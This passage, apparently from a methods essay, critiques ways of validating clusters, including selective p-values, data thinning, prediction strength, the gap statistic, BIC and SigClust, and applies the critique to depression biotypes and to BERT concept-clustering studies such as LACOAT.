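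Both results are correct under their own assumptions. In the second case, items in the upper half do have higher underlying values on average. But those values lie on a continuum with a single peak, so rejecting the null hypothesis does not support the claim that separate groups exist.

In a milder case, Chen and Witten ran k-means with k = 6 on 1,500 images of handwritten zeros, which they treated as data with no clusters. The standard test gave tiny p-values for every pair of clusters. The selective p-values were mostly moderate, but a few were small, mainly for pairs whose average images looked quite different. People may well write zeros in different ways, and the selective test can detect such differences even if the handwriting doesn't fall into distinct types.

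A significance test does not directly support the number claim either. In the earlier example where k-means merged the groups at 0 and 4, a test of the two resulting clusters should clearly reject the null hypothesis even though k is wrong. The test also cannot establish the use claim, because it uses only the clustered data.

Researchers rarely know the noise level, and clustering makes it hard to estimate. The natural estimate is the variance within clusters, but k-means makes that variance as small as it can. On the bell curve, it is 0.36 when the true variance is 1. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, simulated data from a single Gaussian group and gave Chen and Witten's test the within-cluster estimate. The test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level. Using the covariance of the whole sample instead makes the test less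 sensitive, because real differences between groups inflate that estimate. At one separation, the test detected 18% of real differences with the whole-sample estimate and 78% with the true covariance.

Newer tests avoid estimating the noise. The test in *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) assumes the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, while Chen and Gao's test allows any covariance. It compares the observed clusters with random rearrangements of their points that have the same overall mean and covariance and produce the same clusters. It rejected 5.7% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level and detected 99% of real differences at the separation mentioned above.

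The drawback is a stricter null hypothesis, under which every point in the two clusters has the same underlying value. Differences within a single cluster are enough to make this hypothesis false, so rejecting it establishes less than rejecting the hypothesis that the two clusters have equal averages.

A more basic problem is that a neural network normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same input, so there is no measurement noise to estimate. A researcher who applies these tests to activations therefore has to decide which variation to treat as random, and the p-value depends heavily on that decision.

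### Data thinning

Sample splitting failed because the test points' own values determined their labels. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, avoid this by splitting each observation instead of the sample. Every item then appears in both the training data and the test data. For a Gaussian observation x with known noise variance σ², an even split is

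x⁽¹⁾ = x/2 + z  and  x⁽²⁾ = x/2 − z

where z is freshly generated Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ²/4. The noise already in x contributes σ²/4 to the covariance of the two parts, and z contributes −σ²/4. The two contributions cancel, so for any given underlying value the parts are independent. The researcher clusters the first parts, carries each item's label over to its second part, and runs an ordinary test there. As in the method of Gao and colleagues, the null hypothesis can be that the average underlying value is the same in both clusters.

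If all the spread in the bell curve is noise, the labels from the first parts carry no information about the second parts. Both groups then have an expected mean of 0, and the absolute value of t exceeds 2 only about 5% of the time. For the same reason, a classifier predicting the labels from the second parts would score about 50%, whereas on the original data it scored more than 99%.

High accuracy after thinning still would not show that the items form separate groups. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the rest of the spread is real, the two parts of an item nearly always fall on the same side of 0, and accuracy can reach about 94%. In that case the classifier has detected real variation, but the variation is continuous.

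Thinning also makes the data used for clustering noisier. An even split leaves half of the information about the underlying values in each part, so the clusters may differ from those in the full data set. A researcher can put more information into the part used for clustering, but this leaves less for the test.

Data thinning depends on knowing the right distribution. It is simplest for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as some gene-expression data, because the researcher can flip a coin to assign each counted molecule to one of the two parts. It does not work for single yes-or-no values. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) notes that thinning is useful only if the splitting step does not depend on the unknown parameter.

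For Gaussian data, the problem is again the noise variance. Neufeld and colleagues show that if the researcher uses σ̃² instead of the true σ², an even split leaves a covariance of (σ² − σ̃²)/4 between the parts. If the true variance is 1 but the researcher thins the data using the within-cluster variance of 0.36, the parts have a correlation of about 0.47, and 200 points give a t-statistic of nearly 6 even though there are no groups.

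Chen and Gao report a proof that nobody can split a single multivariate Gaussian observation into independent parts without knowing its covariance. Such a split is possible with several observations, but the parts mix values from different items, so an item clustered in one part has no counterpart to test in the other.

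## Tests that can reveal the absence of clusters

Some tests cluster a second sample and check whether the same clusters return. Others run the clustering algorithm on simulated data without groups and check whether the real data score better. Either comparison can provide evidence against the clusters, whereas a classifier trained on the cluster labels will nearly always predict those labels accurately.

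Ullmann and colleagues describe a general procedure for the tests that use simulated data. The researcher chooses a null model, which describes data without groups, and a score for the quality of a clustering. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose clustering scores at least as well as that of the real data. Ullmann and colleagues warn that a test can reject an unrealistic null model for reasons unrelated to groups, for example because the real features are correlated and the simulated ones are not. Chang and colleagues write that many unsupervised problems have no null distribution to compare the results with.

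### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, propose a test that needs no null model. The researcher splits the data into a training half and a test half and clusters each half separately into k clusters. The training centres then assign the test points to clusters a second time. For each test cluster, the researcher counts the pairs of points that stay together under the training centres. Prediction strength is the share of pairs that stay together in the worst test cluster:

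ps(k) = min over test clusters j of (pairs in j that stay together) / (all pairs in j)

The researcher averages the prediction strength, ps(k), over several random splits and chooses the largest k whose average reaches a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. With k = 1, all pairs of points stay together, so ps(1) is always 1 and the method can return a single cluster.

Unlike held-out accuracy, prediction strength falls if the two halves produce different borders.

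Tibshirani and Walther applied the test to gene-expression data from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had described at least four classes. With hierarchical clustering, prediction strength was 0.53 for two clusters, 0.42 for three and 0.34 for four, so the test supported only one cluster. They note that their dendrogram differed from the earlier study's because they used a different clustering method and fewer genes.

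They also simulated eight kinds of data, with 50 data sets of each. When 200 points filled a ten-dimensional cube evenly, the k-means version of the test returned one cluster every time. It found the correct three clusters in all 50 data sets with 1,000 features. When the data had four overlapping clusters, it chose four only once and chose one 35 times.

The cube is an easy case, however. A cube has ten equally good directions for a cut, so two samples will usually produce different cuts. An elongated cloud has one best direction. Suppose k-means cuts a long Gaussian cloud across its long axis, and the training half puts the cut 0.05 standard deviations away from the test half's cut. About 4% of the points in one test cluster then fall on the wrong side of the training cut. A pair from that cluster stays together if both points are on the same side, which happens with probability

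0.96² + 0.04² ≈ 0.92

The other test cluster stays whole, so prediction strength is 0.92, well above 0.8, although the data have no groups.

A displacement of 0.05 is realistic, because sampling error typically puts the two k-means cuts about that far apart when each half has 1,000 points from a bell curve. With 100 points in each half, the typical displacement is about 0.16, and prediction strength falls to about 0.78. Collecting more data therefore makes this false result more likely.

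Tibshirani and Walther prove that, in large samples, prediction strength is 1 at the true number of clusters and at most about 2/3 for any larger number. The proof assumes well-separated, round clusters in at least two dimensions. When k is too large, k-means has to split a round cluster, and it can do so equally well in any direction. In a plane, the share p of points that change sides between two random cuts is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of p² + (1 − p)² is 2/3.

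The guarantee fails on a line, which has only one direction. In the earlier example of three equal groups centred on 0, 4 and 10, if the points are spread evenly within each group, the unique best solution for k = 6 splits every group in half. With a few hundred points per group in each half of the data, prediction strength will usually exceed 0.8, so the rule would give at least six clusters.

### Why stable clusters need not be real

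Prediction strength measures a form of stability, the tendency of an algorithm to return similar clusters on new samples from the same source. The usual argument for using stability to choose the number of clusters is that a wrong number forces the algorithm to split or merge true clusters arbitrarily, so the result changes from sample to sample. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál show in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this argument holds only for symmetric data.

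The distance between two clusterings can be defined as the probability that a random pair of points is together in one and apart in the other. An algorithm is stable if the expected distance between its clusterings of two independent samples goes to zero as the samples grow. An algorithm that minimises an error, such as the squared distance in k-means, is provably stable whenever a single clustering has the lowest error on the full distribution. With a large sample, the clustering it finds has an error close to the minimum, so if only one clustering attains that minimum, the result must be close to that clustering. The same is true of a second sample, so the two results are close to each other. The proof does not assume that the data has gaps between clusters.

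When points are spread evenly over an interval, the single best k-means solution for any k cuts the interval into k equal segments. K-means is therefore stable for every k, even though the data have no groups.

Their next example has two real groups, with points spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, splitting either group is equally good. The best centres are 2, 13 and 15, or 1, 3 and 14, and the algorithm's choice varies from sample to sample. If the second interval holds slightly more than half of the points, splitting that interval is better, so the wrong k becomes stable. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters, since most real data are not perfectly symmetric.

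*Stability of Clustering* (Simon, 2007) reports a proof that k-means is stable if and only if the best clustering is unique. *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (Rakhlin and Caponnetto) shows that when the solution is unique, the clusters stay stable even if new data replace the entire sample. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) prove that the amount of data near the cluster borders sets an upper limit on instability. Clusters separated by wide gaps are therefore stable, but Ben-David and von Luxburg also give examples of stable clusters without wide gaps.

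These theorems assume that the algorithm finds the best solution, which k-means often fails to do. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg, 2009) studies the algorithm as people run it in practice. If the data have well-separated clusters and k is too large, the clustering that k-means returns depends mainly on how many starting centres land in each true cluster. That number can vary between runs, so a k that is too large can look unstable even when the best solution is unique. With a suitable choice of starting centres, stability therefore often picks the true k. This finding assumes well-separated clusters, so we can't rely on it when we don't know whether the data have any.

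Raw stability scores also need a baseline, because instability rises with k even on data without clusters (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*). One correction divides instability by its value on null data, which researchers often create by shuffling each feature separately. However, shuffling removes correlations between features, so an elongated cloud becomes a rounder one with no clear best way to split it. A single Gaussian with correlated features can then look far more stable than its null data.

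### The gap statistic

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, measures whether added clusters reduce the squared error faster than they do on featureless data. The formula is

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k] − log W_k

where W_k is the squared error with k clusters and E* is the average over reference data sets whose points fill a box evenly. The usual rule chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. Because Gap(1) is defined, the method can return one cluster.

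The gap statistic correctly indicates one cluster for data drawn from a bell curve. Splitting the data into two clusters reduces the squared error to 36% of its original value, compared with 25% for evenly spread points, so the gap is larger at k = 1 than at k = 2.

With more than one feature, the gap statistic's result depends on the box from which it draws its uniform reference data. If two features with equal variance and correlation ρ come from a single Gaussian, the best split into two clusters removes a share (1 + ρ)/π of the squared error. A box aligned with the original features is a square, and the best split of uniform data in a square removes 37.5%. The Gaussian's share exceeds 37.5% once ρ is above about 0.18, so in a large sample even such a weak correlation makes the gap statistic report at least two clusters in data that has no cluster structure.

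Aligning the box with the principal components, the axes along which the data vary most, fixes this. Splitting the box in half across its long axis then removes 3/4 of the variance along that axis, while splitting the Gaussian the same way removes 2/π, or 64%. The comparison therefore favours one cluster at any correlation.

In simulations by Tibshirani and Walther, the gap statistic's results depended heavily on whether it used the original axes or principal components. On two long, widely separated clusters, the original-axes version never chose k = 2 in 50 attempts, while the principal-component version always did. When the two long clusters were close together, the principal-component version chose a single cluster all 50 times. On the data with 1,000 features, the original-axes version found the correct three clusters only eight times.

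### Mixture models and the Bayesian information criterion

Researchers usually choose the number of components in a Gaussian mixture model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In the form where lower is better,

BIC = −2 log L + m log n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, m is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. This method needs no simulated null data, because a model with one component competes directly with the others.

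Model selection can reject a single-component model even when it is correct. In *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) drew 200 observations of eight variables from a single Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.30 between every pair of variables. In all 1,000 repetitions, BIC selected a mixture model with two to four clusters.

The penalty probably explains much of this. Eight variables have 28 correlations. With 200 observations, each parameter adds log 200, or about 5.3, to the penalty, so the correlations in a single Gaussian add about 148. An extra component with no correlations and the same variances as the others needs only eight means and a weight, which add about 48. Two or three such components placed along the main direction of variation can imitate the correlations with a smaller penalty, and they then look like groups of people with low, middling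 and high scores.

Toffalini and colleagues found the same pattern in 92 of the 191 published studies they reviewed (48%), where the clusters differed mainly in being low or high on most variables. Researchers reported testing a one-cluster solution in only 86 of the studies, and in 65 they considered only solutions with two or more clusters. The low and high groups may be real, but clustering a continuum would also produce them.

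Their main simulation compared mixture models with hierarchical clustering and a variant of k-means whose centres are data points. They used 3, 6 or 12 variables, average correlations of about 0, 0.2 or 0.5, and samples of 50 to 2,000, with 500 data sets for each combination. For hierarchical clustering and the k-means variant, they tested one cluster against two with a separate significance test and otherwise chose k by the silhouette.

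On data from a single population with almost uncorrelated variables, all three methods nearly always found one cluster, except that mixture models sometimes found two in very large samples. At a correlation of about 0.2, all three did clearly worse, especially with many variables. At about 0.5, only the mixture models usually found one cluster, and only with at least 250 observations. This fits the explanation above, because with stronger correlations and more data, describing the correlations directly improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. For the other two methods, larger samples produced more false clusters.

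The methods also missed real groups. When two groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations on each variable, which Toffalini and colleagues consider typical for cognitive psychology, the assignments were usually no better than chance. The distance-based methods sometimes reported the correct number of clusters, two, but only because the correlations had led them to split the data in the wrong place, so a correct k is weak evidence that the clusters are correct.

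One recommended approach is to test the one-cluster solution first and to reduce correlated variables to fewer, uncorrelated dimensions before clustering. The reduction removes the correlations that cause most of the false clusters, but it doesn't help when the true differences are small.

### SigClust

SigClust, which Huang and colleagues refined for data with many features, uses a single Gaussian as its null model. Unlike the box in the gap statistic, the Gaussian has the covariance estimated from the data, so the null data are just as elongated. The score, called the two-cluster index, is the squared error with two clusters divided by the squared error with one. The researcher simulates many data sets from the Gaussian and splits each one in two with k-means. The p-value is the share of simulated indices that are at least as low as the observed one.

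The expected index of a large Gaussian sample is the unexplained share of variance in Huang and colleagues' formula, which follows from the position of the best cut. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which are the variances along the principal axes. Cut the cloud through its mean with a flat border perpendicular to a direction w of length 1. The half-cloud means then lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, at

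± √(2/π) × Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

In one dimension with variance 1, this gives the familiar ±0.798. The cut reduces the average squared error by the squared distance of each half's mean from the overall mean:

(2/π) × (wᵀΣ²w) / (wᵀΣw)

The fraction on the right is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when w points along the longest axis. Without a cut, the average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues. The expected index is therefore

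1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

If the longest axis holds 40% of the variance, the index is 1 − 0.637 × 0.4, or about 0.75. A single Gaussian of this shape would therefore produce two clusters that explain about a quarter of the variance, but it would not account for an index of 0.60.

SigClust can reject its Gaussian null model even when the data contain no groups. Evenly spread points on an interval have a cluster index of 0.25, while a bell curve has 0.36. With 200 points, chance rarely produces a difference that large, so SigClust would very probably reject the null model. The rejection would be correct because the points do not follow a Gaussian, but no gap divides them into groups. Before taking a rejection as evidence of groups, researchers have to rule out other departures from a Gaussian.

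SigClust can also miss an obvious gap. Suppose the data form two long parallel strips with a narrow gap between them. With k = 2, k-means cuts across both strips, because this reduces the squared error more than separating them does. The index is then close to its expected value under the null model for a cloud of that length, so the test is unlikely to detect the strips.

### The depression biotypes

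The dispute over subtypes of depression shows what such a comparison adds to a cluster-then-predict pipeline. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale and colleagues (2017) used brain scans to look for groups of patients. They measured connectivity between brain regions, selected the measures that correlated with symptoms, and combined these into two dimensions. They then used hierarchical clustering to divide the patients into four "biotypes" and trained classifiers to predict a patient's biotype from the connectivity measures.

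Those classifiers could help with diagnosis if the biotypes are real, but their accuracy cannot show that they are, because a classifier could also learn to separate the four quadrants of a single round Gaussian cloud.

Dinga and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on different patients, and it again produced clusters. They then clustered data simulated from a single Gaussian in the same way and compared the real and simulated results on two indices of cluster quality. The real data did not score significantly better, so they provided no evidence against a continuum.

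The original study claimed that distinct groups exist, and a single Gaussian is the obvious alternative to test. Depression may still have subtypes, because the test may have missed weakly separated ones and used different patients from the original study.

### Counting peaks

Researchers who define clusters as dense regions separated by sparser space can test for that directly. *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* (Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein, 2016) compares methods that reduce the data to one dimension and then test for more than one peak. The dip test measures how far the observed distribution is from one with a single peak. Silverman's test smooths the data until only one peak remains, and rejects the hypothesis of a single peak if this takes too much smoothing.

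The null model includes every distribution with a single peak, so evenly spread points and skewed distributions give no systematic reason to reject it. SigClust can reject its null model for such data because they aren't Gaussian. None of these methods uses cluster labels, so their results don't depend on a clustering algorithm.

Reducing the data to one dimension is the weak point. One option is to project the data onto the first principal component. For the two parallel strips, this component runs along their length, so the projection has no gap and the test misses the groups. Another option is to test the distances between all pairs of points, because well-separated clusters produce many short distances within clusters and many long ones between them. However, Adolfsson and colleagues warn that distances can be misleading when the data have many features.

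These tests also cannot detect two real groups that overlap so much that their peaks merge, because the null hypothesis is a single peak. In one dimension, two Gaussian groups of equal size and spread form a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart.

### Statistical power

A test that finds no clusters is informative only if it would probably have found them had they existed. This probability is called power, and Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020) estimated it in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*. They simulated groups of data points with two features and varied the distance between the group centres, Δ, from 1 to 10 standard deviations. They counted the data as clustered if the silhouette reached 0.5, a traditional threshold. Each result below comes from 100 simulated data sets with two equal-sized groups, clustered by k-means.

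| Total sample | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 58% | 82% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 40 | 3% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| 160 | 0% | 22% | 100% | 100% |

At Δ = 3, power falls as the sample grows, whereas in an ordinary significance test it would usually rise. This is probably because groups at this distance typically have a silhouette just below the threshold of 0.5. Chance often pushes the silhouette over the threshold in small samples but rarely does in large ones. More data therefore helps only if the groups are far enough apart.

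Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 observations per expected group, and clustering only when the expected separation is large. Methods that allow partial membership did better at moderate separations. With 160 observations and a separation of Δ = 3, fuzzy c-means, a version of k-means with partial membership, reached 98% power using a silhouette score adjusted for partial membership.

They also report no false positives in 100 data sets without groups, but those data sets had two uncorrelated features, so the result doesn't carry over to strongly correlated features. Splitting a bell curve in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.55, so in a large sample the 0.5 threshold would count it as clustered. A sufficiently elongated Gaussian cloud would be counted as clustered for the same reason.

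With many features, the 0.5 threshold is too strict. In another simulation by Dalmaijer and colleagues, with 1,000 observations of 15 features, the silhouette of the raw data stayed below 0.5 even when two equally sized groups differed by 2.1 standard deviations on every feature. Random differences across many features increase all distances, so distances within and between groups become more alike. With 25 uncorrelated features, two groups whose centers are four standard deviations apart would have a silhouette of only about 0.13. The value of 0.072 in Yu and Chiu's dietary study, which also used 25 features, is therefore weaker evidence against groups than it looks.

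### What the labels leave out

Many researchers cluster patients to predict an outcome such as survival. *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters* (Harrell, 2024) proposes testing whether cluster membership keeps the information relevant to that prediction. The test needs an outcome not used in the clustering and two sets of predictors. Set A contains k − 1 yes-or-no variables that record each patient's cluster. Set B contains each patient's distances to all k cluster centres, which also show whether the patient is typical of the cluster or close to a border.

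The researcher fits models with A, with B and with both. The likelihood-ratio χ² measures how much each model improves on one without predictors. The share that membership captures is

adequacy of A = χ²(A) / χ²(A and B)

If this share is close to 1, the distances add little and the labels are a fair summary. If it is low, the labels leave out useful information.

For example, suppose an outcome rises steadily along the bell curve, and a patient's exact position explains half of its variance. Squared distances to the two centres are enough to recover that position. Membership explains 64% of the variance in position, so it explains about 32% of the variance in the outcome. For a linear model with n patients, χ² is −n log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variance explained. The adequacy is

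log(1 − 0.32) / log(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The labels have lost almost half of the predictive information. If the outcome instead jumps at 0 and is otherwise flat, cluster membership captures all of the predictive information and the adequacy is 1. The data are the same bell curve in both cases, so high adequacy shows that the split is useful for this outcome, which is closer to the use claim than to the existence claim. It shows only an association, not that the cluster causes the outcome.

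Harrell gives the example of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who claimed to have found five subtypes of diabetes. He cites a direct comparison by Dennis and colleagues in which models that predicted outcomes from patients' own characteristics did better than the subtypes.

He also suggests checking that the clusters are compact. For more than four-fifths of patients, the distance to their own cluster's centre should be less than one-fifth of the median distance between centres. In the bell curve cut in half, only about 37% of points are that close, so it correctly fails. But the check is very strict, because two Gaussian groups on a line would have to be about 6.4 standard deviations apart to pass, and two round ones in a plane about 9.

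Harrell also wants researchers to show that a simple classifier, such as multinomial logistic regression, *cannot* easily predict the clusters from simple features, which reverses the logic of the cluster-then-predict pipeline. If it can, the clusters may add little to those features. This is a sensible test of whether the clusters are worth having, but not of whether they exist, since widely separated groups are also easy to predict.

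| Favourable result | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction strength above 0.8 | Clusters that change substantially between samples | A single elongated cloud, or a stable but wrong k |
| Gap statistic chooses k > 1 | Points that fill the reference box evenly | A single cloud with correlated features, if the box follows the original axes |
| BIC chooses several components | A single Gaussian as the most economical model among those compared | A continuum that several components describe more cheaply |
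| SigClust gives a small p-value | A single Gaussian with the estimated covariance | A single cloud with another shape, or k > 2 |
| Dip or Silverman test gives a small p-value | A single peak in the one-dimensional summary | Any particular k or assignment of points |
| Silhouette above 0.5 | A round Gaussian cloud, given enough data | A strongly elongated Gaussian cloud |
| Harrell's adequacy close to 1 | A large loss of information about the chosen outcome | A continuum on which the outcome changes at the border |

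## Classifiers trained on clusters of activations

Interpretability researchers cluster activations to find the categories a network has learned, without naming the categories in advance. They usually call the clusters concepts. Some also train a classifier to predict the cluster labels from the same activations. A high score is weak evidence that the groups are real, just as it was for countries or diets. But most of these researchers use the classifier only to assign new activations to existing clusters, and they defend the concepts mainly with other evidence, such as human ratings or changes in the network's output.

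### A thousand groups of words

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for categories that linguists had not already defined. BERT is a language model with 12 layers, each of which computes a new activation vector for every word. A word's vectors differ from sentence to sentence because they depend on context. Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news text and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words and words that were very rare or very common. Memory limited how many occurrences they could use, because Ward's method needs about 400 gigabytes to cluster 200,000 vectors.

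Neither the elbow nor the silhouette method gave reliable results, so k = 1,000 was chosen by cluster size. The aim was to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. This is a sensible way to get clusters that people can inspect, but it would probably lead to a similar k for any data set of this size, whether or not the data fell into groups.

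Three annotators examined 279 of the last layer's clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. These two were siblings, meaning that Ward's method merges them directly with each other. The annotators also examined 187 clusters together with their siblings and judged that 142 (76%) would form a meaningful group with their sibling.

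Percentages and sums of money are each a meaningful group, and together they form another, decimal numbers. The annotators' judgements therefore cannot show that 1,000 is the right number of concepts. Considerably fewer clusters would probably have passed the same test. More clusters might have passed too, since nobody asked the annotators whether smaller pieces of the clusters were also meaningful.

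The ratings are better evidence for the existence claim than a classifier's accuracy would be, because the annotators judged words and sentences instead of vectors. But they mainly show that words with similar activations have something in common. If meaning changes gradually across the space, any small, compact region will contain related words, wherever its borders run. Researchers could test for this by showing annotators the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, in groups of the same size as the clusters. If annotators found 87% of those groups meaningful too, the ratings would not support the particular borders that Ward's method drew. Dalvi and colleagues define a concept loosely as a meaningful group of words, and most of their clusters meet that definition, but it does not require gaps between the groups.

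They added the classifier later to label more words than Ward's method could process. Ward's method has no rule for assigning new points, so they first gave each new word the label of the nearest centroid. This worked poorly, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes. Logistic regression did better, with 75% precision on held-out data. To raise the precision, they kept a new word only if the classifier gave its most likely cluster a probability above 0.97. They labelled almost a million words this way.

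All this requires only the prediction claim, and Dalvi and colleagues do not offer the 75% as evidence that the concepts exist. However, the 0.97 threshold changes the data. On the bell curve cut in two at 0, a classifier is least certain near 0, so keeping only the points it is confident about would remove the middle of the curve and leave two groups separated by a gap that was not in the original data. Anyone who treats the labelled words as a sample of BERT's concepts may therefore overestimate how well separated those concepts are.

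This could affect a case study in the same paper. Dalvi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons (single coordinates of the activations) that could identify a category. They needed 74 neurons for the general category "person" but only 19 for a cluster that the annotators had labelled as Muslim names, and concluded that their data set helps to find specialised neurons. Some of the difference may come from the labelling, because the labels for "person" came from an existing linguistic data set, while a linear classifier assigned the labels for the names using BERT's activations, and the threshold removed the doubtful cases.

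### LACOAT

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, use such clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, has four modules:

1. ConceptDiscoverer clusters the activations of words from the training text with Ward's method, separately for each layer.
2. PredictionAttributor finds the words in a new sentence that contributed most to the network's prediction. It scores each word with integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up the output's sensitivity to the word as the input grows from zero to its actual value. It keeps the top words that together account for half of the total.
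3. ConceptMapper, a logistic regression trained on the cluster labels, assigns the activations of these words to clusters.
4. PlausiFyer gives the sentence and members of the cluster to ChatGPT, which describes what they have in common.

Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT to tasks including part-of-speech tagging, with 600 clusters, and sentiment classification of film reviews, with 400. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R, on each task. In the last layer, the most influential token for sentiment is a special one whose vector represents the whole sentence, so the explanation is usually a cluster of similar sentences.

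The ConceptMapper paper evaluates its method by clustering all the activations, then training the classifier on 90% of them and testing it on the other 10%, the same design as in the British dietary study. The score therefore measures only how well logistic regression reproduces the cluster assignments from Ward's method, although the paper calls the test labels a "gold annotation".

In BERT's lowest layers, ConceptMapper assigned 100% of the test activations to the correct cluster on both tasks. The assignment is easy at layer 0 because the network has not yet mixed in any context, so all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector. The sample contained 5 to 20 occurrences of each word, so almost every test occurrence had near-copies in the training data, and the classifier only had to learn which cluster each word belonged to.

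In the last layer, the accuracy was 84.19% for parts of speech and 68.24% for sentiment. Yu and colleagues suggest that the clusters lie closer together there because vectors in higher layers tend to point in similar directions. They report in support that the correct cluster was among the classifier's top five predictions 99.05% of the time for parts of speech and 94.24% for sentiment. But a continuum cut into hundreds of cells would give the same result, since the classifier would usually rank the correct cell second or third when it placed a point just across a border. The curved borders of Ward clusters may also contribute to the errors.

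For sentiment, the paper's own figures suggest a further explanation. Training on a two-way task pulls the activations into two groups, so dividing them into 400 clusters splits each group into many pieces. The table shows how many of the 400 clusters draw at least 90% of their members from reviews with the same sentiment, alongside ConceptMapper's accuracy.

| Layer | BERT: one-sentiment clusters | BERT: accuracy | RoBERTa: one-sentiment clusters | RoBERTa: accuracy | XLM-R: one-sentiment clusters | XLM-R: accuracy |
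|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 45 | 99.95% | 55 | 100% |
| 8 | 49 | 93.3% | 141 | 87.4% | 71 | 98.1% |
| 9 | 70 | 90.4% | 352 | 75.4% | 89 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 156 | 83.1% | 375 | 65.8% | 349 | 89.1% |
| 11 | 223 | 76.8% | 378 | 65.9% | 366 | 71.0% |
| 12 | 311 | 68.2% | 380 | 70.8% | 375 | 55.3% |

In all three models, accuracy falls as the clusters match the sentiment labels more closely. Both changes happen earliest in RoBERTa. Other things also change with depth, so the pattern does not prove the explanation. Llama 2, which Yu and colleagues did not train further, fits the pattern less well. Its accuracy fell from 97.55% in layer 0 to 49.46% in layer 8, then rose to 66.47% in layer 32, the last layer. Still, treating high accuracy as a sign of real concepts would mean trusting layer 0 most, where the clusters are mostly unrelated to sentiment.

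### Task labels and human ratings

Yu and colleagues make the existence claim when they describe the clusters as word facets that the model has learned, and the use claim when they give a cluster as the reason for a prediction. ConceptMapper's accuracy supports neither claim, but Yu and colleagues have three other kinds of evidence.

One check on the clusters is their agreement with task labels. In 87% of the part-of-speech clusters from BERT's last layer, more than 90% of the words share a single tag. The tags come from people, so they are independent of the clustering algorithm. But the network was trained to predict these tags, so it is unsurprising that its last layer separates them. The agreement also can't validate divisions within a tag, because cutting a pure cluster in half anywhere produces two pure clusters. With 600 clusters and 44 tags, there are about 12 matching clusters per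 tag. High purity therefore supports a division into parts of speech, or into positive and negative reviews, but not the existence of 600 or 400 separate concepts.

The second kind of evidence is human ratings. Four annotators rated explanations for 50 predictions, though the appendix mentions 100. They saw a relation between the input and the cluster in 48 cases and said the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17. As with the BERT annotations, an arbitrary cell of nearby activations might be rated as highly, since its members would also resemble the input.

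In a second study, annotators rated LACOAT as at least as useful as two other explanation methods for 89% of the samples, including ties. They saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers but only one layer's explanation from each of the other methods. The result supports LACOAT as a useful display, but the study did not test whether LACOAT's clusters are real.

### Subtracting a concept

The third kind of evidence, an intervention on the network, can bear on the use claim. Yu and colleagues took the cluster that LACOAT had selected for a prediction, subtracted its centroid from the sentence vector in RoBERTa's last layer, and had the model classify the altered vector. On film reviews, this changed 43.98% of the predictions and lowered accuracy from 96.31% to 55.91%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed only 0.14% of the predictions. On toxic comments, subtracting the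 centroid changed 46.44% of the predictions, and subtracting a random vector changed 0.13%.

This large contrast could arise even if the clusters were arbitrary. Suppose each sentence vector has 768 coordinates, as in RoBERTa. The first is 3 for positive reviews and −3 for negative ones, and the model classifies a review as positive if this coordinate is above 0.5. The other coordinates vary smoothly and don't affect the prediction. A clustering algorithm then splits each class into 200 clusters along those coordinates.

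Every positive piece has a centroid whose first coordinate is 3. Subtracting it from a positive review reduces the review's first coordinate to 0, so the model now classifies the review as negative. Subtracting a negative centroid from a negative review also leaves 0, and the prediction stays negative. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, half of the predictions change and accuracy falls to 50%, close to what happened in RoBERTa. A random vector of length 3 almost never changes a prediction, because its length is spread over all 768 coordinates and it typically changes the first one by only 3/√768, or about 0.11.

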